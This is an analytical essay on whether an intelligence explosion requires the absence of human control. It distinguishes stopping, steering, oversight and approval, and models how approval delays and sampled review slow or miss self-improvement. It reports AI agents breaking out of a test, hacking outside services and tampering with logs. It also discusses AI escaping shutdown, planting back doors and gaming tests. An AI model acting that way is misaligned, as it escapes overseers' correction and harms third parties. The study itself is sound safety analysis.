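Keeping the process halted can be harder than halting it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an economy so dependent on AI that pressing the off switch would cut off people's livelihoods. It compares AI to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense costs. A government could still turn everything off, but if it had to turn it back on within days, it would not have the power to stop an intelligence explosion.

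Steering is the ability to determine what the systems aim at and what people use them for. Hendrycks and colleagues compare controlling an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research, to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission. They think control would take continual adjustment, because no safeguard designed at the start could anticipate every later problem. Steering is absent if the people in charge change the goal but later generations of the system keep pursuing the old one.

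A sensible definition of control is reliable influence over a system's aims, which comes in degrees. Control can't mean perfect obedience, because no system can fully obey the order "Disobey my orders," an argument that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) repeats.

Oversight means that people understand the systems' work well enough to find and correct faults. Chan and colleagues worry that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to do this. A laboratory could restore the opportunities fairly quickly by giving reviewers access and time, but expertise would probably take much longer to rebuild. A laboratory could test oversight by planting known faults in the automated research and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they miss most of the serious ones, oversight is absent, even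 if they read many reports.

Approval at each step means that a person must agree before any new system is trained or deployed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a related term, "human in the loop", as people reviewing and approving a system's actions before it carries them out. In an intelligence explosion, the actions that matter most are training and deploying new systems. Chan and colleagues describe an explosion as a very rapid series of decisions to train and deploy systems, and suggest that governments could attach conditions to these decisions, such as a limit on how far capabilities may rise in a given period.

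Approval is the easiest of these to check, since a company's records should show whether any system started work before a person approved it. But a manager can easily meet this requirement without exercising any judgement, for example by approving forty successors in an afternoon. The Safety Report's glossary uses the term "automation bias" for the general tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny of their outputs.

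Chin and colleagues' account of a control loop helps explain why someone can have some of these abilities without the others. Someone in control of a situation has to repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, in pursuit of goals that they have set. Oversight corresponds roughly to sensing, approval to deciding, the power to stop to one kind of intervention, and steering to setting the goals. Any one of these can fail while the others still work.

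### Who holds control, and whether they could regain it

The phrase "human control" doesn't specify which humans have control. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who holds it, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a highly capable AI. The state endangers every other state if it loses control of the AI, and it threatens its rivals' survival even if it keeps firm control. Chan and colleagues treat the second kind of danger separately from loss of control, under the heading of eroding checks on power.

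Even an opponent can have some control. A rival state that could sabotage a company's data centres and keep them out of action could stop the research without having any say in its goals or knowing much about what the systems were doing. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) concludes that constraints on an explosion imply that "AI could be controlled by human organizations". That could be true even if one organisation had all the control.

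Claims about humanity need particular care because no central body makes decisions for it. Chin and colleagues point out that a group can set and achieve goals without a leader, citing the mathematicians who published jointly as Nicolas Bourbaki from the 1930s. But those mathematicians met regularly and criticised every draft together. Anyone who claims that humanity could stop an intelligence explosion should be able to say who would give the order and who would carry it out.

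People also disagree about whether control has to be exercised or only has to be available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as an ability to influence a system's behaviour, which people can have without using. Chin and colleagues also define it as an ability, but they add that being in control is "an active state" that involves doing something. They note that nobody controls the sunrise, even though it reliably happens as people would like.

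Whether people can have control without using it depends partly on what "control" means. The power to stop can go unused and still exist, like an emergency brake, and so can the power to steer if the people in charge are content with the present goal. Oversight requires people to actually study the research, since they won't understand it otherwise, and approval at each step exists only while people practise it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people who depend on automated processes to lose the skills they would need to take command again, so a power that nobody has used for years may have disappeared without anyone noticing.

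It also matters whether people could get control back. A laboratory that loses track of a project for a week, pauses it and catches up has had a very different experience from one whose system has spread to computers that nobody can trace. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, tried to put such differences on a scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and judged 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They then distinguish three degrees:

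- A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The scale is supposed to measure both how severe a loss is and how persistent, but Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of economic damage for both, so a scenario that scores high on one also scores high on the other. Their chart cannot represent a loss that does little damage at first but that nobody can reverse. An argument about takeoff needs that category, since a company might permanently lose the ability to recall a system long before the system did serious harm.

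### A company that can cut the power but cannot follow the work

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that does world-class work at about 100 times human pace. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a similar AI. The copies choose the experiments, train their own successors and put them to work. The company's board meets once a month and can cut the power to every computer involved, and no copies exist anywhere else. None of the staff can follow the research any more, but the results are excellent, and the board votes to continue at each meeting.

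The staff could easily have fallen behind, because the copies do as much work as a million human researchers. Even if one reviewer could check the output of a hundred researchers, the company would need 10,000 reviewers, and Chan and colleagues put the number of researchers at today's frontier companies in the thousands.

| Sense of control | Does the company have it? | Does the company use it? | What would change the answer |
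|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | Yes | No, the board votes to continue | A copy running on computers that the company cannot reach |
| Steering | Unclear | It sets goals, but cannot tell whether the systems pursue them | A reliable way to find out what the systems aim at |
| Oversight | No | It has none to use | Reviewers or trustworthy tools that can find serious faults |
| Approval at each step | No | It has none to use | A rule that each successor must wait for the board's agreement |

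Steering is the hardest case to judge because, without oversight, the board can't tell whether the systems are doing exactly what it wants or something else that produces excellent results for now. The board may still be steering, but it has no good grounds for saying so.

A rule requiring the board's agreement for every successor would change only the last row of the table. The board would then be approving systems it can't judge. The rule might still be worth having, because it would slow the process down and create regular chances to stop.

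The company could probably reverse its position. It could shut down its systems and spend a year studying what they have done, as long as it still employs people who could learn to understand that work. If it lost the ability to shut them down, it could no longer recover in this way.

The answer also depends on whose control we mean. A government may have the legal authority to shut the company down, but it can't use that authority if it doesn't know about the research. The public has no direct power over the project. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the research is "under human control," because one is thinking of the board's ability to switch it off and the other of the staff who can't follow the work, or of everyone outside the company.

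### How official and scholarly texts define the loss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems end up "outside of anyone's control" and people have no clear way to regain it. This is much narrower than a lack of control as the report's glossary defines control. A system that behaves in unwanted ways for a day, until its developer fixes it, is briefly out of control by the glossary's definition, but it isn't a loss of control scenario. The word "anyone's" narrows the definition further. If a foreign state stole a company's system and ran it successfully, this wouldn't be a loss of control scenario either, because the state would control the system even though the company had lost control of it.

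*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a different wording from the same report, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A situation can fit one wording and not the other. If people could recover only by shutting down most of the world's data centres, the path would be clear but extremely costly. The path would be unclear if nobody had yet worked out how to recover, even if the solution turned out to be inexpensive.

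The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which accompanies its AI Act, defines loss of control more broadly. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the risk comes from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss doesn't have to be difficult to reverse. Stix and colleagues think this definition arguably covers events that have already happened, such as a coding system wiping a production database after being told not to change anything. The Safety Report's definition doesn't cover that case, because people easily regained control.

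The "or" in the Code's wording could mean that people lose control when they lose any one of these abilities, or only when they lose all of them. Stix and colleagues take the first reading, since they count a failure to direct the system reliably as a loss of control. On the second reading, a working off switch would mean that nobody had lost control.

Official definitions also differ on how control is lost. The Safety Report's section on loss of control focuses on "active" loss, in which AI systems undermine human control. It treats "passive" loss, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily, mostly as a separate topic. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, passive loss could happen if competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. *The 2026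 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that people could also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. The company with the monthly board meeting is heading toward passive loss, because its systems haven't resisted anyone.

Chan and colleagues write of "loss of oversight and control", treating the two as separate, and their sense of "control" is closest to power to stop. They argue that weaker oversight makes people more likely to lose control, because faulty systems could corrupt the development of their successors or get around the measures meant to contain them. They warn that more capable systems might form persistent networks outside their operators' infrastructure, which people would struggle to contain, and that the result could at the extreme be human extinction.

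Philosophers debating autonomous weapons and vehicles have developed a more demanding idea, "meaningful human control", which Hendrycks and colleagues mention in passing. The best-known account, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), sets two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The "tracing" condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it who properly understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it.

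Their account doesn't require anyone to give orders constantly. A self-driving car could be under meaningful human control while its passenger sleeps, and someone with a finger on the off switch might lack meaningful control if they had no idea what the system could do. The account comes from ethics, where an important question is who is responsible when something goes wrong. It is less useful for predicting whether a process will continue, because someone who doesn't understand a system can still turn it off.

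Chin and colleagues define control most broadly, as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. People can lose this ability without any AI gaining control. If AI-generated fake evidence swamped the courts, for example, judges could lose the ability to reach reliable verdicts. People might also keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling AI.

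| Definition | Must the loss be hard to reverse? | Has the company with the monthly board meeting lost control? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, glossary | Yes | No, because it can halt the systems |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes, if it can't reliably direct the systems and that alone is enough |
| Chan and colleagues | Not specified | It has lost oversight, which puts control at risk |
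| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No | Probably, because nobody there understands the systems well enough |
| Chin and colleagues | No | It depends on the company's goals and whether it can reliably achieve them |

The broad definitions make the second condition easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. Chin and colleagues say that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time. If any of these count as an absence of human control, the condition was already met somewhere before anyone built a language model, and meeting it is very little evidence about whether an explosion is possible. The Safety Report's definition has the opposite drawback, because the explosion may be over by the time a situation meets it.

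### When the control belongs to the AI

So far, "control" has meant people's control over AI. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) instead defines an agent's control as the set of actions it can carry out, given its permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authority. In this sense, an AI that can only answer questions has little control, while one that can move money, run laboratory equipment and change its own permissions has a lot.

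So when Luuk recommends "restricting control", he means giving AI systems fewer powers. In its usual sense, the phrase would mean giving people less authority over AI, which is the opposite of his view. The paper also uses the usual sense at least once, when its introduction mentions technological supremacy "beyond human control", so a reader can't reverse the meaning throughout.

The confusion can also make compatible claims look contradictory. Luuk analyses a fast and catastrophic takeoff as a chain of six conditions, one of which is that the AI quickly gains enough control to cause a catastrophe. In the two-condition argument, an explosion requires control to be absent. Both claims could be true, because the first is about the AI's control over the world and the second is about people's control over the AI.

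They aren't exact opposites either. A company might let a system manage an entire data centre and still be able to cut the building's power, so both would have a lot of control. Or a government might use an AI that is only permitted to give advice, and follow the advice so faithfully that ministers no longer decide anything themselves. That AI has almost no direct control in Luuk's sense, but the ministers have suffered a passive loss of control. Stix and colleagues avoid the problem by using "permissions" for what an AI system is authorised to do and "affordances" for the resources and opportunities available to it. Substituting these words for "control" makes most of Luuk's recommendations clear.

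Luuk's evidence also concerns permissions. He simulates agents that look for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. In a digital setting with nine useless hypotheses for every real one, a superintelligent agent finishes 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary agent. When ten of the real hypotheses need a slow authorisation before they can be tested, it finishes only 2.8 times as fast. Both agents have to wait for the authorisations, but the wait takes up a larger share of the superintelligent agent's total time because it wastes so little time elsewhere.

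The simulation gives some support to the idea that limits on what AI may do can slow it down, although it doesn't model any real system. It doesn't show that anyone could halt the agents or understand their work. Luuk also accepts that such barriers are weakest in purely digital domains, where tests are quick and a system may not need anyone's permission to run them. AI research is mostly digital, so his strongest results, which concern physical experiments, don't carry over easily to the software loop.

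### Inferring one absence from another

Probably the most common error in arguments about control is to conclude from the absence of one kind that another is also absent. For example, someone might argue that nobody at the company can follow the research, so it is out of human control, so nobody can stop it. The first claim is about oversight, and the last is about the power to stop the research. The phrase "out of human control" connects them only because it can mean the lack of either.

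People also wrongly assume that having one kind of control means having the others. A company that can switch its systems off at any time has the power to stop them, but that doesn't mean the systems are pursuing the company's goals or that anyone would notice if they weren't. Conversely, a company that doesn't require approval for each new system may still have good oversight if its staff examine the systems carefully afterwards. And if a company loses the power to stop its systems, a government may still have it, since it may be able to cut off the electricity from outside.

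Comparisons between human and machine intelligence are especially likely to blur the difference between losing oversight of an AI and losing the power to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI produced by an intelligence explosion could be as hard for people to contain as an adult would be for a group of three-year-olds. The comparison strongly supports the claim that people would lose oversight, because three-year-olds don't understand what adults are doing. It gives weaker support to the claim that people would lose the power to stop the AI, because three-year-olds could keep an adult in a room if someone had already locked the door and the adult couldn't open it. To conclude that nobody could stop the AI, one must also show that it would try to prevent a shutdown and could succeed.

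Losing oversight can sometimes lead to losing the power to stop AI systems. Without oversight, a company might not notice its systems copying themselves to outside computers. It could still cut the power before the copies left, but afterward it would no longer be able to stop them. Chan and colleagues' worry about weaker oversight follows this pattern. It is a prediction about what would happen over time, so it needs evidence about the systems' abilities and motives and about the company's security.

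If "control" means the power to stop, moving from the second step of the two-condition argument to its conclusion is the same kind of mistake. The board that votes every month to continue satisfies the second step but still has the power to stop.

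## Testing whether an explosion needs the absence of control

Anyone who still thinks that an explosion requires the absence of human control must either find the company with the monthly board meeting unrealistic or have some other connection in mind. There are four candidates:

- Definition: a process counts as an intelligence explosion only if people can't control it.
- Cause: an explosion happens because people have given up control or never had it.
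- Consequence: an explosion comes first, and people lose control because of it.
- Absence of prevention: an explosion happens only if nobody prevents it.

### What each reading implies

The substitution check already disposes of the definitional reading, which makes the second condition true by choice of words.

An intelligence explosion will happen only if nobody stops it, but the same is true of any event. A wedding takes place only if nobody cancels it, and that doesn't mean weddings require the couple's families to be powerless. The condition also holds for events that nobody can prevent, such as earthquakes, but knowing it doesn't help a city protect itself. For an explosion, the condition is useful only to the extent that somebody could stop it.

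The consequence reading is easy to confuse with the causal one because both can make the same "only if" sentence true. If every fire produces smoke, then there is a fire only if there is smoke, but blowing the smoke away doesn't put the fire out. Similarly, if every explosion destroyed human control, an explosion would occur only if control were absent by the end. Having control at the beginning would not make a society safe, because the explosion would take that control away.

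This is how Chan and colleagues see the connection, since they list loss of control among the risks of an explosion.

The two-condition argument offers protection only on the causal reading, which says that human control prevents an explosion for as long as people have it. Some kinds of control probably do slow AI research, so this reading is worth testing.

People who don't separate the two conditions can also switch between claims without fully examining either. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, warns against "round-robin" arguments, in which someone says that it doesn't matter whether an explosion is possible because monitoring would prevent it, and then, when a critic doubts the monitoring, replies that its failure wouldn't matter because an explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky suggests estimating how fast AI could improve if it met only the obstacles that exist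 today, and considering new monitoring separately. Estimating the speed first also makes practical sense, because preventing an explosion is worth the effort only if one might otherwise happen.

### Four combinations of explosion and control

If explosion and control are separate matters, they can combine in four ways. In this table, "control" means the power to stop, which is what people usually mean when they say humans could prevent an explosion.

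| | Someone has the power to stop | Nobody has the power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A company authorises several years of progress in six months and could end it on any day | Automated research outruns its safeguards and continues against orders |
| No explosion | AI progress speeds up moderately, and companies can still halt it | An economy depends on AI too heavily to switch it off, or someone releases a system that nobody can recall |

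The present is closest to the bottom left. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post from late 2026, quotes a METR study which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That would mean two years' progress in one year, a large acceleration but not years of progress in months. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

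In the post, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity defends the use of AI to improve AI as a long-standing practice. He objects to the narrower practice of letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. A company could make heavy use of AI to improve AI without giving it that control.

People could also lose control without an intelligence explosion. The gradual dependence that makes AI too disruptive to switch off could develop even if AI improves at an ordinary pace. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that one person could cause a loss of control by telling a capable AI agent to "survive and spread". The agent might copy itself to scattered data centres and steal money to pay for more computing power. An agent that was already very capable could do this without improving further.

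There has already been a partial loss of control without an intelligence explosion. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks only for himself, thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. So a government that prevented an intelligence explosion could still lose control of AI in other ways.

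The two-condition argument rules out the top-left cell of the table, an explosion that people authorise and could end. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the evidence has to come from other runaway processes and from models.

### A chain reaction that people could stop

Yudkowsky describes a process that ran away under close supervision. On 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. The number of neutrons in such a reaction grows exponentially if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1.

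Rods covered in cadmium absorbed neutrons and kept k below 1. As the team pulled a rod out in stages, the neutron level rose and levelled off each time. Fermi then ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a 16,000-fold increase, until he shut the reaction down, which he could have done at any point.

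He had time to do so because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of fission products. The value of k was 1.0006, and without the late neutrons the reaction would have died out. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

Yudkowsky uses the pile to introduce the idea of self-sustaining growth, not as evidence that AI would behave the same way, and he points out two differences. Fermi understood uranium and neutrons well enough to predict when the reaction would sustain itself, but nobody understands thinking machines that well. An AI that would benefit from growing might also try to get around whatever was slowing it down, which uranium can't do.

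Fermi's pile shows that a process can sustain its own growth while people keep the power to stop it. Fermi could stop the reaction because it grew slowly, was well understood and didn't resist. An AI project might have none of these advantages.

### Generation time in Ord's model

Ord has worked out what a delay does to a self-improving process. In his model, AI research proceeds in rounds. In each round, the current system helps to produce a better one, and the time this takes is the generation time. The model has two main quantities:

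- Aₙ is the AI's capability after n rounds.
- Tₙ is the generation time of round n, so n rounds take T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ in total.

The research equation that Ord takes from economics treats improvement as continuous rather than as a series of rounds. If the returns to research effort are high enough, capability in the equation becomes infinite on a particular date, which Ord calls "singular" growth. He finds this much harder to get once the model includes rounds. If each round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability is still finite at the end of the year.

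Ord proves that capability grows without limit by some finite date only if both of these conditions hold, and that it always does so if they do:

- The sum of all the generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, is finite.
- Capability would eventually pass every level if the rounds went on for ever.

The generation times must therefore shrink quickly. If the rounds take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time still grows without limit. But infinitely many rounds fit into one year if they take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Bigger gains per round can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

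Now suppose a person must approve each new system, which takes at least h days. If the machines' part of round n takes mₙ days, then Tₙ ≥ mₙ + h, and n rounds take at least n × h days. That total grows without limit as n increases, so any fixed delay, however short, rules out singular growth.

This extreme kind of explosion can happen only if each step can go ahead without approval. That condition is not sufficient, because Ord thinks technical constraints will probably keep generation times above some minimum even then. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite.

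The result is not very reassuring either, because a delay of one minute per round would rule out singular growth but still allow 1,440 rounds a day.

### Ten rounds with and without approval

Suppose each round doubles capability. The machines' part of the work takes 90 days in the first round, and each later round takes them half as long as the one before. The table compares a project that needs no human approval with one that waits 14 days for approval in every round.

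| Round | Machine time in this round | Days elapsed, no approval | Days elapsed, 14-day approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 days | 90 | 104 |
| 2 | 45 days | 135 | 163 |
| 3 | 22.5 days | 157.5 | 199.5 |
| 5 | 5.6 days | 174.4 | 244.4 |
| 10 | 4.2 hours | 179.8 | 319.8 |
| 20 | 15 seconds | 180.0 | 460.0 |

Ten rounds make the AI 1,024 times as capable. Without approval, they take about 180 days, and any number of further rounds would add almost no time. With approval, they take about 320 days, and each later round takes about 14 days, almost all of it spent waiting for people.

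At the starting pace of one doubling every 90 days, twelve doublings would take almost three years. At one every 14 days, they still take only five and a half months. Three years of progress in less than six months is an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, even though a person has agreed to every step.

A longer delay could prevent an explosion. If approval took 45 days, twelve of the later doublings would take about a year and a half. If it took 90 days, progress would never be faster than at the start. So whether an explosion can happen with approval at each step depends on how long each approval takes compared with how long a round takes now.

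Ord expects progress in a real explosion to accelerate at first, as machines replace people and generation times fall, then continue at a steady but very fast exponential rate, and finally level off as improvements run out. In the example, a 14-day approval would set the speed of the steady phase.

The example assumes that each round only doubles capability, which might not be true. A developer who has to wait two weeks between rounds has good reason to attempt more in each one. In one of Ord's examples, each round raises capability from A to A + A². Starting from 1, five approved rounds raise it to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. Ord's list of restrictions includes a limit on how much capability may rise per month, which would cover this case.

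Some improvements might also avoid approval. If the rule covers only newly trained models, a system could still redesign its scaffold, the software through which it uses tools and organises its work. Ord notes that this loop can take seconds. He expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same, but until then the system would be improving without anyone's approval.

### What a reviewer could check in 14 days

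Two weeks is long enough for some useful checks. Reviewers could run standard tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and ask experts to try to defeat the safeguards. They could also confirm that the developers used the agreed data and computing power, and inspect a sample of the changes the previous system made to its successor.

Reviewing a random sample of changes is a good way to find common faults, but not rare ones. If 1 per cent of the changes contain a fault that reviewers would recognise, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty change. If a system has hidden a single back door among a million changes, a sample of the same size has only a 0.03 per cent chance of including it.

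Reviewers could not observe how a system behaves over months of use, and they would probably miss an ability that nobody had thought to test for. Good results might also mislead them, because a model might pass a two-week test by being good at passing tests. Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes trains them to cheat more cleverly.

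The reviewers' job also gets harder with each round, unless their tools improve. By the tenth round, a system 512 times as capable as the original finishes its part of the work in about four hours, and the reviewers still have only 14 days to judge a doubling of capability.

### The case that an explosion defeats control

All of these figures assume that the systems wait for approval. Yudkowsky doubts that people could rely on this. His argument has roughly these steps:

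1. A self-improving AI could become much more capable in what is, for people, a short time.
2. For almost any goal, an AI can achieve more if it has more resources and is more intelligent. It therefore has a reason to seek both, whatever its goal is.
3. It has the same reason to get around anything that prevents it from doing so, including human restraint.
4. Plans that depend on people reacting to the AI and restraining or punishing it are therefore unlikely to work in the long run.

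The worked example shows how a reaction can come too late. Suppose no approval is needed and a board meets every 30 days. On day 150, the board sees systems four times as capable as at the start, which may seem manageable. By the next meeting, on day 180, there is no limit in the model on what the systems can do. The board could have stopped the project on day 150 but may not have seen a good enough reason to.

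In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI first rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on other computers. By the time those easy gains run out, it is clever enough to design proteins. It orders them by email from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular factories. People have few opportunities to intervene because the AI never has to wait for a new chip factory.

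The conclusion depends heavily on speed. Yudkowsky also describes a milder "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually takes over more of the economy's thinking and growth accelerates less quickly. He says people would then have some chance to react.

It also depends on the AI's goals. The second step is about most possible goals, not the ones careful designers might choose, and the evidence from existing systems is mixed. The agents in the OpenAI incident got past human-made barriers, but in Christiano's account they did not come to see people as obstacles to overcome or aim at a full takeover. The incident is better evidence that AI systems can break out of restraints than that they will try to resist human control in general.

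Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about fully autonomous AI research, their "intelligence recursion". If people start one at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards, losing control is "highly likely and the default". They give several reasons:

- To control the whole process, people must control its beginning, and safeguards for current AI are only moderately reliable.
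- Nobody can run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages without risking the disaster that the tests are supposed to prevent.
- Safeguards need continual adjustment as the systems change.
- Safeguards use up time and computing power, and developers in a race may decide to do without them.

Limited reliability matters because small risks add up over repeated rounds. Suppose each round carries a 5 per cent chance that the new systems come to pursue the wrong goals and nobody notices. If the rounds are independent, the chance of this happening at least once in ten rounds is about 40 per cent. One failure could be enough, since a single unaligned AI might, as Ord points out, deliberately corrupt all of its successors.

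The 5 per cent is only an illustration. Hendrycks and colleagues give no model or measured failure rate to support "highly likely", so the phrase expresses their judgement. It also applies only to a recursion at full speed with existing safeguards. Their chart of possible outcomes of an American project to build superintelligence includes a path on which the United States keeps control of a recursion but doesn't reach superintelligence.

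If Yudkowsky and Hendrycks et al. are right, a fast explosion causes the loss of control. The two-condition argument is then less reassuring, because people could have every kind of control when the process begins and still lose it by the end.

### Slower research, AI overseers and aligned systems

One reply is that people can choose to go more slowly than the machines allow. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves hope for a slow recursion, supervised by several countries, that might eventually produce a superintelligence. Christiano thinks AI development should probably slow down now, until people have the security, governance and risk management they need to slow or stop it later. He thinks this partly because shutting AI down would be harder than it sounds.

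Going more slowly reduces the risk only if people use the extra time to find faults. With a 5 per cent risk in each round, as in the calculation above, the risk over ten rounds is about 40 per cent whether the rounds take ten weeks or ten years. If better checks reduced the risk in each round to 1 per cent, the risk over ten rounds would fall to about 10 per cent.

This reply also partly supports the two-condition argument. Hendrycks and colleagues call thorough human review a final backstop, but say it has the effect of "capping machine speed at human speed". If that is right, a project can have an explosion only if it gives up such review. The absence of control would then be a cause in the sense the argument requires.

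Supporters of AI-assisted oversight hope to avoid this choice. AI systems could check one another's code and data for back doors, and other tools could look for signs of deception in a system's internal workings. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest using AI to forecast whether the safeguards will fail in the next round. They think AI systems will have to help improve the safeguards because the supervised systems will be changing so quickly.

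Checks of this kind could keep up with the research, but people would then have to trust the systems doing the checking. If those systems come from the same training process as the ones they check, they might have the same faults, or they might miss a kind of deception that people have never seen either. Planting known faults would help measure how well these systems detect them, but it would not reveal much about faults that nobody has imagined. AI-assisted oversight could make an explosion compatible with human understanding, but nobody has shown that it works at the speed of an explosion.

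A different reply is that systems with the right goals wouldn't need restraining. Yudkowsky thinks it is possible, though difficult, to build an AI that keeps the goals its programmers chose while it improves itself, so he says even a very fast takeoff is not necessarily bad. He also thinks designers could in principle make an AI that prefers not to improve faster than they can verify, though he expects this preference to be hard to build in.

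Sarma borrows three principles for designing AI from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it is uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from people's choices. It has no built-in goal of protecting itself. Such a machine would have little reason to resist being switched off, so people could keep the power to stop it throughout an explosion without ever needing to use it.

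This description of an explosion under human control is coherent, but it doesn't show that such an explosion is likely. People would have to get the goals right before the fast rounds began, and have good evidence that they had done so. An explosion of aligned systems might not need restraint, but starting one without a period of careful oversight first would be reckless.

### Which connection holds for each kind of control

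The answer to whether an explosion needs the absence of control is different for each of the four senses of control.

| Sense of control | Does an explosion require its absence? | How its absence is connected to an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | No, because people may have it and not use it | A possible consequence, if the systems resist or escape |
| Steering | No, if the systems keep the goals that people give them | A possible consequence, if a fault passes to later systems, and sometimes a cause |
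| Oversight | Probably, if people must do all the checking; perhaps not, if reliable AI can help | Both a cause and a consequence |
| Approval at each step | Only for growth without limit by a finite date, or if each approval takes long enough | A cause, because removing the wait shortens every round |

Losing control could cause an explosion if a system improved itself faster than its developers wanted, for the reasons Yudkowsky gives. The developers would then have lost control before the explosion, and the explosion might not have happened if they had kept it. But a company could also start an explosion on purpose.

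The claim that an explosion requires the absence of human control is most plausible if "control" means oversight. Thorough human checking takes time, so a developer who wants the fastest possible progress has to reduce it. Faster progress leaves even more work unchecked, and a fast rival makes it harder to pause and catch up on checks. A laboratory could therefore give up oversight gradually while still having a working off switch.

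## Judging whether people could stop it, and would

An off switch prevents an explosion only if someone uses it in time and the work doesn't simply continue somewhere else. Any stop depends on a chain of five links:

1. Someone notices the danger. This link is weak if outsiders discover a problem before the developer does, or if the developer finds it weeks later in old records.
2. Someone has the authority to order a halt. This is weak if nobody can say whose decision it is, or if the only people who can decide would lose a lot of money by stopping.
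3. A means exists to carry out the order. This is weak if research continues on computers or projects that the order doesn't cover.
4. Rivals stop too, or are too far behind to catch up during the halt. This is weak if the halt has to last longer than the leader's lead.
5. The stop holds until the danger has passed. This is weak if work resumes before anyone has fixed the faults, or if outsiders can't tell whether it has resumed.

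One broken link can make the other four useless. If each link worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about a third of the time.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents that were each supposed to work alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with records of their activity. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI attributed it to its agents on 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

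That attack and a second breach in September led OpenAI to halt work twice. Anthropic has also held back training twice, the second time without being prompted by an incident.

- OpenAI, summer. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its scores on practice tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives two triggers, the attack and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Smaller training runs continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.
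- OpenAI, September. A research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training now runs without internet access.
- Anthropic, summer. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.
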